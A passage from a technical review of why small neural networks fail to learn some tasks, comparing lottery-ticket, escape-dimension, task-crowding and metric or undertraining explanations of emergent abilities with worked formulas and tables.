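where $r$ is the number of parameters, $T$ the number of training steps and $m$ the number of examples. A shortage of one resource can therefore be offset by more of another. If a researcher keeps the dataset and training time fixed and varies only the size of the network, small networks will fail and large ones will succeed, and the result will look like a minimum size. With more data, the observed threshold moves down.

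In Frankle and Carbin's original conjecture, a ticket is a whole subnetwork. Edelman and colleagues instead treat a single neuron as a ticket, and a network has far fewer neurons than subnetworks.

### Winning tickets that stop winning

Martinelli and colleagues tested the original conjecture with small networks that they knew could hold a solution. They used a "teacher" network with four hidden neurons and fixed weights to generate the correct answers, and trained "student" networks to imitate it. A student with four hidden neurons can copy the teacher exactly, but training brought only 7 of 100 such students to an error of practically zero.

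The starting weights of the seven successful students are winning tickets. Martinelli and colleagues put each one into a five-neuron network, with random starting weights for the fifth neuron, and trained the whole network. They repeated this with 30 different fifth neurons for each ticket. About 65 percent of these runs succeeded, compared with 7 percent of random four-neuron starts, so a winning ticket made success much more likely but didn't guarantee it. The fifth neuron changes the network's output and therefore the updates to the other four, so it can push them away from the solution they would have reached alone.

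They also tried this with tickets from one of Frankle and Carbin's image networks, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They restored some of the pruned connections and chose their starting weights so that the ticket's first update would point as nearly as possible in the opposite direction. Training then continued normally. Test accuracy fell at nearly all levels of pruning, but the added connections helped at the most extreme levels.

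When they gave the restored connections random weights instead, the tickets did as well as before or slightly better. A large network normally starts with random weights, so this control is closer to ordinary training than the adversarial version. Martinelli and colleagues reply that a single counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee. That is true, but the image experiment gives little reason to think that random neighbours often spoil a ticket in practice, and the case for that rests on the tiny student networks.

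The third experiment measured how quickly the failure rate falls as width increases. It used a different four-neuron teacher and 4,000 students at each width from four to seven neurons. A five-neuron network contains 5 groups of four neurons, a six-neuron network 15, and a seven-neuron network 35. If each group had an independent chance of success and one success were enough, failures would almost vanish with one or two extra neurons. The observed failure rate fell much more slowly.

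### Can a different definition of a ticket save the lottery account?

Supporters of the lottery account can reply that the experiment counts the wrong things as tickets. Martinelli and colleagues work out two other ways of counting themselves. In one, each neuron is a ticket, and the network succeeds if at least four neurons do. In the other, only groups that share no neurons count as separate tickets, so an eight-neuron network has two.

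The table compares the predictions for a made-up case in which half of all four-neuron students fail. For widths that are not multiples of four, it allows fractions of a group, as Martinelli and colleagues do.

| Width of student | Every group of four is a ticket | Each neuron is a ticket | Only separate groups are tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 neurons | 3% fail | 18% fail | 42% fail |
| 6 neurons | 0.003% fail | 6% fail | 35% fail |
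| 7 neurons | 3 in 100 billion fail | 1.5% fail | 30% fail |

The measured failure rates lay between the predictions of these two alternatives and matched neither. Martinelli and colleagues suspect that failures may decline even more slowly than exponentially, but four widths are too few to tell. The results do not fit a lottery in which every subnetwork counts as a ticket, but a lottery with a modest number of tickets remains possible.

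Theoretical work gives some support for treating neurons as tickets. In the model analysed in *Feature Purification* (2020), a neuron wins if its starting weights favour one feature of the data strongly enough, and it then grows towards that feature. With $d$ features, a network needs only slightly more than $d$ neurons for every feature to have at least one winner. Martinelli and colleagues also discuss a 2026 paper by Pinson, who describes learning as a race between neurons to be the first to learn a feature.

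These analyses work best when neurons hardly affect each other, for instance when each responds to a separate part of the input. Martinelli and colleagues don't rule out a lottery in such cases, but they object to using it as a general explanation without saying what a ticket is and when tickets are independent.

### How an extra neuron opens a way out

The escape dimensions account is based on what happens to a bad local minimum when the network gains a neuron. It doesn't require a wide network to contain a good subnetwork at the start.

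Splitting one neuron of a narrow network that is stuck in a local minimum gives a wider network with two copies of that neuron. Both copies keep the original input weights $w$, but one gets $\gamma v$ of the original output weight $v$ and the other gets $(1-\gamma)v$. These add up to $v$, so the network's output is unchanged and the gradient is still zero.

The copies can now move apart, which a single neuron couldn't do. Shift the input weights of the first by $(1-\gamma)\delta$ and those of the second by $-\gamma\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small change in some direction. To a first approximation, the two shifts cancel. For smooth neurons, what remains changes the loss by about

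$\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma(1-\gamma)\,\delta^{\top} M \delta$

where $M$ is a matrix that depends on the network's remaining errors. If $\delta^{\top} M \delta$ is negative for some $\delta$, the loss falls when the copies separate in that direction, provided $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. If it is positive for every $\delta$, the loss falls for values of $\gamma$ outside that range. At a perfect solution there are no errors, $M$ is zero, and no such way down exists.

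A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions. Fukumizu and Amari proved in 2000 that local minima of a narrow two-layer network turn into sets of saddles in a wider one, and later work extended this to deeper networks. Martinelli and colleagues call the new downward directions escape dimensions. Gradient descent may still not escape, because parts of these sets can be local minima and it may spend a long time on nearly flat stretches.

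A three-neuron student that got stuck while learning from a four-neuron teacher illustrates the process. When one of its neurons was split in two at the start of training, the new network followed almost the same path, slowed down near the old minimum, and then escaped to match the teacher. The example shows the mechanism clearly, but it doesn't establish whether the extra neuron helped by providing an escape or by adding capacity, because the three-neuron student could not have copied this teacher.

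A second example avoids this problem. A four-neuron student had room for the solution but got stuck in a local minimum. Adding a fifth neuron let it escape and reach a lower loss, but it then ended in another local minimum. Martinelli and colleagues note that no one can tell in advance how many extra dimensions a network needs to reach a perfect solution.

### When good minima outnumber saddles

Martinelli and colleagues use a 2021 count by Simsek and colleagues to explain why very wide networks almost always succeed. A wide network can represent a perfect solution in many ways, by duplicating useful neurons or adding neurons whose effects cancel. It can also represent the best imperfect solution of each narrower network in many ways, and these representations are its saddles. Both numbers grow quickly with width, but the number of perfect solutions grows faster and overtakes the number of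 saddles at about 1.5 times the width the task requires.

This happens sooner for very small networks. With a four-neuron teacher, the formulas give 51 sets of saddles and 24 sets of perfect solutions at a width of four, but 181 sets of saddles and 360 sets of perfect solutions at a width of five. Yet about a third of the five-neuron students in the ticket experiment failed, even though each started with a winning ticket. Training can therefore fail often even when sets of perfect solutions outnumber sets of saddles.

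Martinelli and colleagues acknowledge that the count leaves out any minima and saddles that don't come from narrower networks, and that it doesn't measure how large a region of starting points leads to each solution. A network with a thousand solutions that training can reach from very few starting points will fail to train more often than a network with one solution that training can reach from almost all of them.

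An experiment with a larger teacher fits the general picture better. The teacher had 30 hidden neurons and had learned to classify handwritten digits, and 50 students of each width were trained to imitate it. Among students slightly wider than the teacher, a few reached a low loss and most ended in a separate cluster with a higher loss. As width increased, more students reached the low loss, and the loss of the others fell too. The lottery account predicts the growing share of successes but doesn't by itself explain why the unsuccessful students also improved. That is easier to explain if extra neurons let a network escape the worst minima even when it doesn't reach the best ones.

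Extra dimensions can also help by making it more likely that a solution is within reach. *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks* (Larsen, Fort and colleagues, 2021) restricted changes in a network's weights to a random subspace with a limited number of directions. As the number of directions increased, the chance of reaching a given loss rose abruptly. The paper's theory explains this rise by how likely a random subspace is to contain a good setting of the weights. Below the threshold, the subspace usually contains no solution, so the problem is closer to a lack of room than to a bad local minimum. A sharp threshold is therefore not enough to identify the cause of failure.

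### What the two accounts predict for small models

Under both accounts, when a small model above the size floor is trained many times, most runs should fail and a few should succeed. If the success rate is 5 percent, there is a 36 percent chance that 20 runs will all fail, and a researcher who stopped after 20 failures could easily conclude that the model was too small.

They also agree that the success rate can change while the size stays the same. Using starting weights from a successful run should make success common, and so should a training method that avoids or leaves bad minima. In the sparse parity experiments, networks of the same width did better when each neuron started with connections to just two random switches instead of all of them. The minimum-size view allows such gains only above the minimum size.

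The accounts differ on whether copying a neuron halfway through training can rescue a stuck model. If success depends on lucky initial weights, the copy should help little, because it adds no new random weights. If the model instead needs an extra dimension to escape along, the copy may be enough. The four-neuron student that escaped with a fifth neuron favours the second account, but it is only one example, and the student still didn't reach the solution.

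Neither account predicts how often a particular small model will succeed. If it succeeds once in a billion runs, only setting the weights by hand is likely to show that the solution fits. This has been done for addition, in networks much smaller than those that usually learn it through training. Testing whether the same small language model learns a task only some of the time requires many runs with different seeds. The experiments on escape dimensions trained networks with a handful of neurons on a single task, so they don't show what happens when a model has to learn thousands of tasks at once.

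## The view that common tasks crowd out rare ones

A model trained on many tasks can fail at one of them even though it is large enough to learn that task and training works as intended. Gradient descent lowers the average loss over all examples, and common tasks make up more of that average. If a small model can't do everything, it may reach the lowest average loss by doing the common tasks well and a rare one not at all. Huang and colleagues argue that this is why small models never learn some tasks. They base the argument on a network simple enough that they can calculate what it should learn at each size.

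### A mixture of regression tasks

In each task, the network receives a list of random numbers $x$ and has to compute some target numbers from it. The targets depend on $x$ only through certain weighted sums of its entries, which are the task's features. The strength $\lambda$ of a feature is the variance in the targets that it accounts for, which is also the error that results from ignoring it. Task $k$ makes up a fraction $\pi_k$ of the training examples. Features of different tasks have nothing in common, so learning one task doesn't help with another.

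A shared encoder turns $x$ into $N$ numbers, where $N$ is the width of the network. Each task has its own decoder, which computes the answer from those numbers. Every example is labeled with its task, so the network always uses the right decoder. The encoder and decoders are linear, so they can only form weighted sums. The tasks therefore compete only for the $N$ numbers that the encoder can pass on.

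With the best possible decoders, the loss on a task is the total strength of the features that the encoder leaves out. The average loss weights each task by its frequency, so leaving out feature $j$ of task $k$ adds

$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}$

to it. Huang and colleagues call this product the feature's utility. An encoder of width $N$ has room for $N$ whole features, and it does best if it keeps the $N$ with the highest utility.

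The encoder can't lower its average loss by passing on blends of features instead of the $N$ features with the highest utility. Let the columns of $U$ be the $N$ orthonormal directions that the encoder keeps, and let $M$ be the matrix whose eigenvectors are all the features and whose eigenvalues are their utilities. The average loss is then $\mathrm{Tr}(M) - \mathrm{Tr}(U^{\top} M U)$. By Ky Fan's theorem, the second term is at most the sum of the $N$ largest eigenvalues, which is what the encoder gets by keeping the top $N$ features whole.

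So a narrow network fails at the rare task even with the best possible weights for the mixture. A better training method or a luckier seed wouldn't help. More data from the same mixture wouldn't help either, because it leaves every utility unchanged.

### When the rare task gets in

Suppose two tasks each have features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The common task supplies 92 percent of the examples and the rare task 8 percent. Multiplying each feature's strength by its task's share of the examples gives utilities of 0.92, 0.23, 0.102 and so on for the common task, and 0.08, 0.02, 0.009 and so on for the rare one. The table lists the feature that each additional unit of width adds.

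| Width | Feature added | Utility | Share of the rare task's variance that the network captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | common task, first | 0.920 | 0% |
| 2 | common task, second | 0.230 | 0% |
| 3 | common task, third | 0.102 | 0% |
| 4 | rare task, first | 0.080 | 61% |
| 5 | common task, fourth | 0.058 | 61% |
| 6 | common task, fifth | 0.037 | 61% |
| 7 | common task, sixth | 0.026 | 61% |
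| 8 | rare task, second | 0.020 | 76% |

The rare task's first feature enters only at width 4 and its second at width 8. If the network trained on the rare task alone, a width of 1 would be enough for the first feature. The required widths also depend on the task frequencies. At 75 and 25 percent, the rare task's first feature enters at width 2 and its second at width 5.

For very rare tasks, the width at which the first feature enters grows roughly with the square root of the task's rarity. In this setup, a task that makes up one example in a thousand needs a width of 32, and one that makes up one in a million needs 1,000. These figures depend on how quickly the feature strengths fall. If the common task had only three features, the rare task's first feature would enter by width 4, however rare the task was.

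### How common tasks undo what the network learned

The utility ranking describes the best network of each width, but not what happens to a rare task during training. Huang and colleagues explain the latter by interference, in which weight updates for common tasks undo what the network has learned about rare ones.

Their smallest example is a network of width 1 with two tasks, each with one feature of equal strength. The encoder has one direction, at an angle $\theta$ from the common task's feature. A rare example turns it towards the rare task's feature, and each common example turns it back. While $\theta$ is small, a common update multiplies it by $1 - 2\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so about $e^{-2\eta G}$ of the angle is left after $G$ common updates in a row. With a learning rate of 0.01, 82 percent is left after 10 updates, 14 percent after 100 and almost nothing after 500.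 When rare examples are far enough apart, the network therefore forgets most of what it learned from one before the next arrives.

A wider network forgets less, according to Huang and colleagues, because it has already learned the common tasks well and their updates have become weak. They prove that the gradient $G_F$ from the common tasks satisfies

$\|G_F\| \le 2\sqrt{\mu_1 \delta_F}$

where $\mu_1$ is the highest utility of any common feature and $\delta_F$ is the residual, the part of the common tasks' variance, weighted by frequency, that the network doesn't yet capture. A wider network can make the residual smaller. In the example with frequencies of 92 and 8 percent, the bound is about 0.98 for a network that holds three common features and 0.33 for one that holds thirty.

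The bound implies that the gradient from the common tasks is weak when the residual is small, but that gradient need not be strong when the residual is large. A narrow network that has reached its best solution for the common tasks has zero gradient from them, even if its residual is large. Updates from the common tasks counteract learning of the rare task only after a rare example has moved the weights away from that solution.

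Another of their results covers this resistance. Take a network that holds the $N$ best common features, and rotate one of its directions by an angle $\theta$ from a common feature with utility $\mu$ towards a rare feature with utility $\pi_r \lambda_r$. The average loss changes by

$(\mu - \pi_r \lambda_r)\sin^2\theta$

If the rare feature has the lower utility, the loss rises and training turns the direction back. Otherwise, the loss keeps falling until the direction has turned 90 degrees, and the rare feature replaces the common one. The weakest common feature is the easiest to displace, so the critical width is the smallest $N$ at which the $N$th common feature has a lower utility than the rare feature. In the example, the critical width is 4, because the fourth common feature has a utility of 0.058 and the rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.08.

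The utility ranking gave the same width, so a researcher who varies only the width of this linear network can't tell whether the rare task failed because the network lacked space for it or because the network kept forgetting it. The formula also rules out the kind of trap that stopped Martinelli and colleagues' four-neuron students, since no barrier separates a weaker feature from a stronger one.

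### The experiments with 32 tasks

Huang and colleagues trained such networks on 32 tasks whose frequencies fell with the square of their rank. The most common task made up 62 percent of the examples and the rarest 0.06 percent. Each network trained for 100,000 steps with 1,024 new examples per step, so it saw about 62,000 examples of the rarest task.

The tasks each network learned closely matched the utility ranking. In the simplest version, every task had one feature of the same strength, so a network of width $N$ should learn exactly the $N$ most common tasks. The results at 17 widths from 1 to 64 matched this prediction as closely as the spacing of the widths allowed. A network of width 1 has room for any one of these tasks, but networks learned the rarest only once their width reached about 32.

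When each task has several features, more features of other tasks have a higher utility than the rarest task's first feature. If the strengths fall as in the worked example and each task has 32 features, there are 113 such features.

In other runs the rare tasks were also more complex. The number of features needed to cover 90 percent of a task's variance ranged from 2 for the most common task to 12 for the rarest. Frequency alone no longer predicted which features a network learned, because the weak features of a common task could rank below the strong features of a rarer one. Utility still predicted the loss on each task well.

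Huang and colleagues extended the runs to a million steps for networks of six widths from 8 to 256, but the networks showed no sign of improving on the tasks they had not learned after 100,000 steps.

These results confirm that gradient descent finds the predicted solution in a network that fits the theory's assumptions. To test forgetting separately from frequency, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for a number of steps and then supplied all the missing examples in one batch, so the total stayed the same. For the rarest task and a gap of 1,280 steps, the missing examples made up about 400 of the 512 in the batch. A narrow network improved at the rare task after each of these batches but lost nearly all of the gain before the next, while a wide network kept part of the gain and built on it. Longer gaps hurt networks of every width, but narrow ones far more.

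The utility ranking can't explain the effect of the gap, since it depends only on frequencies. So forgetting adds to the difficulty, at least when rare examples arrive in bursts. In the main experiments, rare examples averaged more than one every two steps, which left much less time for forgetting. Huang and colleagues report a similar pattern in OLMo language models trained on general text with artificial tasks mixed in.

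### Skills that a network either has or lacks

A linear network gets partial credit for every feature it learns, but many tasks don't work that way. In the sparse parity puzzle, for example, a network gains nothing from finding only some of the working switches. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, had already proposed a theory of crowding out for skills of this all-or-nothing kind, which they call quanta. It makes four assumptions:

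- A network either has a skill or lacks it.
- Networks learn skills in order of how often they are useful.
- The $k$th most useful skill is needed with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$.
- Every skill takes up the same number of parameters, $C$.

A network with $N$ parameters then learns about the first $N/C$ skills. Its excess loss, meaning its loss above the irreducible level, is proportional to the total frequency of the skills it lacks, which falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. The theory therefore explains how a model can gain skills abruptly while its average loss follows a smooth power law. Doubling the parameters doubles the number of skills but reduces the excess loss by only 6 percent if $\alpha = 0.083$, the exponent that Michaud and colleagues measured in the Pythia language models.

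To test this, they trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 units on 500 sparse parity puzzles at once. Each puzzle had 100 switches, only three of which affected the answer, and some puzzles came up much more often than others. Networks below a rough threshold size didn't learn a given puzzle, and this threshold was generally higher for rarer puzzles. The order, with common puzzles learned before rarer ones, was clearer when they varied the amount of data than when they varied network size. They suspect that the starting weights have some influence on which puzzles a network of a given size learns.

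Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived formulas for this problem and compared them with networks trained on five puzzles. They first trained networks on one puzzle and found that it took about four hidden units. From this, their formula predicts that a network needs 8 units to learn the second most common puzzle, 12 for the third and 20 for the fifth, which fitted the averages over repeated runs. In this account, each puzzle has its own minimum size, and a network learns a rare puzzle only if it has enough units for all the more common ones as well.

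In individual runs, a network occasionally used its hidden units for a rarer puzzle and missed a more common one. Nam and colleagues speculate that its starting weights happened to favour the rarer puzzle. For the experiments on network size, they replaced plain gradient descent with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, to improve the chance of escaping the nearly flat saddles that come with too few parameters. So the training obstacles that Martinelli and colleagues describe remain when tasks compete, and they can affect which tasks get the available units.

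Evidence that language models learn this way is weaker. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. For some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at one size, but for most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that predicting these tokens draws on several skills, which would fit the theory but also make a single skill's threshold hard to see.

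### When common tasks help rare ones

All these models treat tasks as independent, so common tasks can only hinder the learning of rare ones. In practice, a network can reuse what it learned from one task in another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) estimates that the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to $\kappa/p$, where $p$ is the share of examples that require the skill and $\kappa$ is its difficulty given what the network can already do. The paper's example is the function $x^8$, which is hard to learn directly but fairly easy for a network that can already square numbers.

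Minniti and colleagues trained networks on 64 parity puzzles of equal difficulty and found that the networks learned the more common ones earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning. In another set of puzzles, some of the answers depended on the answer to a simpler "parent" puzzle. When these dependent puzzles came up about as often as their parents, networks learned the parents first. When they came up five times as often, networks learned most of them before their parents, apparently by computing the answers directly. These experiments examined the order of learning and did not test which tasks a small network never learns. But if a network can reuse what it learned from common tasks to solve a rare one, the rare task's critical width should be lower than a calculation that treats tasks as independent suggests.

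### Does a narrow network have to drop features?

An encoder of width $N$ in a linear network can hold at most $N$ features. A nonlinear network can hold more through superposition, in which features have overlapping directions and the network filters out some of the resulting interference. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then restore it. They controlled the degree of superposition with a setting that makes weights shrink or grow during training. With weak superposition, the network kept the most common features and dropped the rest, much as in the theory of Huang and colleagues. With strong superposition, it represented all the features, but their overlaps caused errors. These errors fell in inverse proportion to width, largely regardless of how the feature frequencies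 were distributed.

Liu and colleagues found that four families of open language models matched the case of strong superposition. This is a problem for any account in which a rare feature is completely absent below a critical width, because these models may represent it at every size, but with interference from other features. The finding concerns how models represent words and concepts, and the toy network leaves out the transformer layers that compute with them. Rare features also still compete with common ones under strong superposition, since the common ones can get the directions with the least overlap.

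### Facts competing with web text

Language models can show a sharp size threshold when two kinds of data compete. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on web text mixed with biographies of 320,000 imaginary people. For each mixture, models below a certain size remembered almost nothing about these people, while models above it got more than 60 percent of the facts right. This threshold was lower when biographies made up a larger share of the mixture.

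They explain this by comparing a model to someone packing a knapsack with the most valuable items. Each additional bit of capacity used for web text lowers the loss by less than the one before, since the model learns the most useful patterns first. Each bit used for biographies lowers the loss by the same amount, because all the facts are equally common. The model therefore uses no capacity for biographies until the gain from web text has fallen to that amount. From then on, it uses all additional capacity for biographies until it has stored them all.

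If the loss on web text falls as $M^{-a}$ with capacity $M$, the marginal value of capacity falls as $M^{-(a+1)}$, and so does the critical ratio of biographies to web text. With an exponent of 0.34, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for model size, a tenfold increase in capacity would divide the critical ratio by about 22.

The models that failed were large enough to store the biographies alone. Allen-Zhu and Li's similar biographies contained 47.6 bits each, and at that rate biographies of 320,000 people would contain about 15 million bits. A model with 70 million parameters could store about nine times that at 2 bits per parameter. Yet such a model got almost no facts right when biographies made up 10 to 25 percent of the training data, and its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30 percent. Even at 25 percent, each person appeared rarely because that share was divided among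 320,000 people.

Longer training barely helped. When biographies made up 20 percent of the mixture, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model 16 times longer, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and its accuracy stayed near zero. A 410-million-parameter model on a harder mixture also failed after four times the usual training. As the share of biographies decreased, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew at first in inverse proportion to the share, then exponentially or faster. This leaves open whether a small model would learn the facts after an impractical amount of training. Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds when models had to calculate the slope of a line through two points, so the effect isn't confined to memorised facts.

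### How far this view opposes the minimum-size view

Both views attribute the failure to limited capacity. On the minimum-size view, the solution to the task is too big for the small model. Huang and colleagues hold that small models fail even when a solution would fit, because their capacity goes to tasks that are more common or less complex. In their simplest experiment, a width of 1 is enough for any one task, but learning all 32 together takes a width of 32. The mixture as a whole therefore still has a minimum size, and the task frequencies determine which tasks a smaller network doesn't learn.

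In the linear network, this rule also lets defenders of the minimum-size view calculate $U$, the capacity that other tasks occupy, by counting the features with a higher utility. But no one has a list of a language model's features with their strengths and frequencies, so the rule can't yet predict the size at which a model such as GPT-3 should learn addition.

Huang and colleagues present their account as complementary to explanations based on expressivity and on how efficiently models use data, and they say a full understanding will probably need all of them. Their linear theory could hardly replace the minimum-size view, because it includes no tasks that require several steps of computation and varies only the model's width. It therefore can't explain why a one-layer transformer never forms an induction head.

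The views differ on what would happen if someone set a small model's weights by hand so that it performed the rare task, then resumed training on the old mixture. The strict minimum-size view implies that no such weights exist. If the original training got stuck in a bad local minimum, the model should keep the solution. If common tasks crowd out the rare one, the model should lose it, because using the same capacity for common tasks lowers the average loss further.

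## The view that the threshold lies in the measurement or the training

The explanations so far assume that the small model can't do the task and that longer or better training on the same data wouldn't help. Both assumptions can be wrong. A small model may get most of a task right and still score zero on a test that gives no credit for partial success. It may also fail because its training stopped too early or used poor settings. In either case, a threshold appears even though the small model has enough capacity for the task.

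### How a strict metric creates a threshold

Suppose every answer has ten digits, and a model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. If a test accepts only completely correct answers, the model's score is that probability raised to the tenth power.

| Digits right | Average wrong digits per answer | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
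| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |

The step from 80 to 95 percent of digits correct is half the size of the previous one, but it raises the score far more. On a 100-question test, the weakest of these models would get every question wrong nine times out of ten.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this effect to challenge the claim that abilities emerge suddenly. They assume that the loss on each token falls smoothly with model size $N$, for example as $(c/N)^{a}$. The probability of a correct token is then $e^{-(c/N)^a}$, and for an answer of $T$ tokens

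$\text{accuracy} \approx e^{-T(c/N)^a}$

while the expected number of wrong tokens is about $T(1 - e^{-(c/N)^a})$. On a graph with a logarithmic size axis, accuracy on long answers stays near zero and then shoots up, while the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. They acknowledge that errors on different tokens aren't really independent.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy rose suddenly with model size. Scoring the same answers by edit distance, the number of changes needed to correct an answer, made the improvement smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest version had better-than-chance accuracy. But four models are weak evidence for a smooth curve, especially with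 a 26-fold gap between the largest two, at 6.7 and 175 billion parameters.

The same reasoning makes the rise in GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition look less abrupt. If every sum had three digits and errors were independent, scores of under 1 percent, 8 percent and 80 percent would correspond to getting under 22 percent, 43 percent and 93 percent of digits right. That is still a large rise, and random guessing would get 10 percent of digits right.

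Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. Other researchers had labeled many abilities in its results as emergent, and over 92 percent of these cases appeared under one of two metrics. One metric gives credit only if the model rates the correct option highest, and the other only if the model's answer matches the expected text exactly. The strength of this evidence depends on how common the two metrics are in BIG-bench as a whole.

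A second analysis looked for sudden improvement by dividing the difference between the best and worst scores by the typical change from one model size to the next. By this measure, at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any emergence. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that this calculation can miss obvious jumps. Four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent get a value of 8.5 (85 divided by 10), which is below the cutoff for emergence.

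### What finer tests find in small models

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, kept the strict metric but measured it much more finely. They had a model generate random answers to a question until one or two passed, up to 100,000 attempts. They estimated the success rate as passes divided by attempts, so the method can detect rates that an ordinary test would record as zero.

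Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and tested them on writing short programs, identifying films from emojis and working with dates. The small models rarely succeeded, but their success rates rose steadily with size. The rates followed $e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$, the same form as in Schaeffer and colleagues' argument. Hu and colleagues used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict that the largest would succeed at 5.987 percent of programming attempts, and the measured rate was 5.990 percent. Their other three predictions were too high by about 2, 3 and 19 percent.

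Not every task followed the formula. Eight BIG-bench tasks require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, success rose faster with size than the formula allows. On the other three, one or both of the two smallest models never succeeded within the limit of 100,000 attempts.

Hu and colleagues considered two explanations for the acceleration. The first is that these tasks need several steps, but they prove that this would slow improvement if each step followed the formula, because the easy steps improve first and the hardest step then limits progress. The second is that a model contains two circuits for the task and succeeds as often as the better one does. A circuit that improves faster with size can start out worse and later overtake the other, and the success rate then rises faster. The second explanation fitted the data better, although they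 call their check of it superficial. If it is right, the acceleration seen with finer measurement comes from circuits that work well only in larger models.

### Partial success and missing parts

A small model that gets part of an answer right may lack a whole component of the procedure rather than have a weaker version of all of it. For example, a network that adds four-digit numbers column by column but has no circuit for carrying would always get the units digit of the sum right, and each of the next three digits a little over half the time. It would get 64 percent of these four digits right on average, and all four right 17 percent of the time. A network with the same per-digit accuracy that made independent errors on every digit would also get all four right 17 percent of the time, so these scores wouldn't distinguish a network that can't carry from one that is just less reliable on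 every digit.

The minimum-size view also allows for gradual progress, because it defines the subnetwork by a chosen accuracy. A network may have room for a procedure that gets 50 percent of digits right but not for one that gets 95 percent right. The metric argument can explain why a curve looks sharp, but it doesn't show that the small model could ever reach the larger one's accuracy.

### Jumps that survive a continuous metric

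In BIG-bench, Google's LaMDA models showed sudden improvement on some multiple-choice tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the jumps vanished when they used the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the correct answer and the probabilities a model gives to the options.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, object that a model's Brier score can improve even if the model learns nothing about the questions. With four options, a model that puts all its confidence in the first one scores 1.5 on average. A model that gives each option 25 percent scores a better 0.75, although it knows no more about the answers. Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as chance level. By that standard, their own models showed no skill on MMLU before a certain point in training and improved after it. Accuracy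 and the probability given to the correct option followed the same pattern.

They also reexamined the LaMDA results. By their reading of the scoring method, chance level on the four tasks was 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16, and only the largest model scored above it. If so, a smooth curve for the smaller models could reflect better-adjusted guessing.

Later work also found jumps on continuous metrics. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found such jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, when they measured the probabilities a model assigned to the answers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuous behaviour in small transformers under continuous internal measures. So the choice of metric explains some thresholds but not all.

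### Abilities that appear at a given loss

The argument about training starts from the fact that models of different sizes are rarely equally well trained. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of twelve tests, accuracy improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems. On these, all three models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. At the same loss, models of different sizes did about equally well.

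They also trained 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters on 33 to 500 billion tokens. All of them scored close to chance on the four harder tests. Those with 6 billion parameters saw at most 250 billion tokens, and a model of the same size learned the tasks when it trained on 3 trillion. A researcher who had only the shorter runs might have concluded that 6 billion parameters were too few.

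If a task required a subnetwork that fits only in large models, a small model should do worse at it than a large one with the same loss. Du and colleagues found no such difference between models with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. They couldn't make the comparison for their smallest models, because none of them showed the four abilities.

Other evidence supports the link between loss and ability. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a correlation of about −0.95 between loss per character and test scores across 31 language models and 12 benchmarks. It also cites a 2023 study of the OPT models in which loss predicted performance on 74 BIG-bench tasks better than model size or training compute did.

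But performance on many individual tasks does not track loss closely. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results on 46 tasks and found that only 18 improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. The other 28 included tasks where scores jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or got worse as loss fell. The training data also affects when improvement begins. Snell and colleagues compared two series of OpenLLaMA models that differed only in their training text. One series began to improve on MMLU at a higher loss than the other, with loss measured on the same separate set of web text.

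The crowding-out view also predicts that models with the same loss have the same abilities. If networks learn skills in order of how much each lowers the average loss, as Michaud and colleagues' theory assumes, then two networks with the same loss on the same data have learned the same skills, whatever their size. With different data, the order changes, and so does the loss at which a skill appears. Du and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against a separate minimum size for each task, at least in the range they tested, but it doesn't favour undertraining over crowding out.

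### Why a small model may not reach the loss

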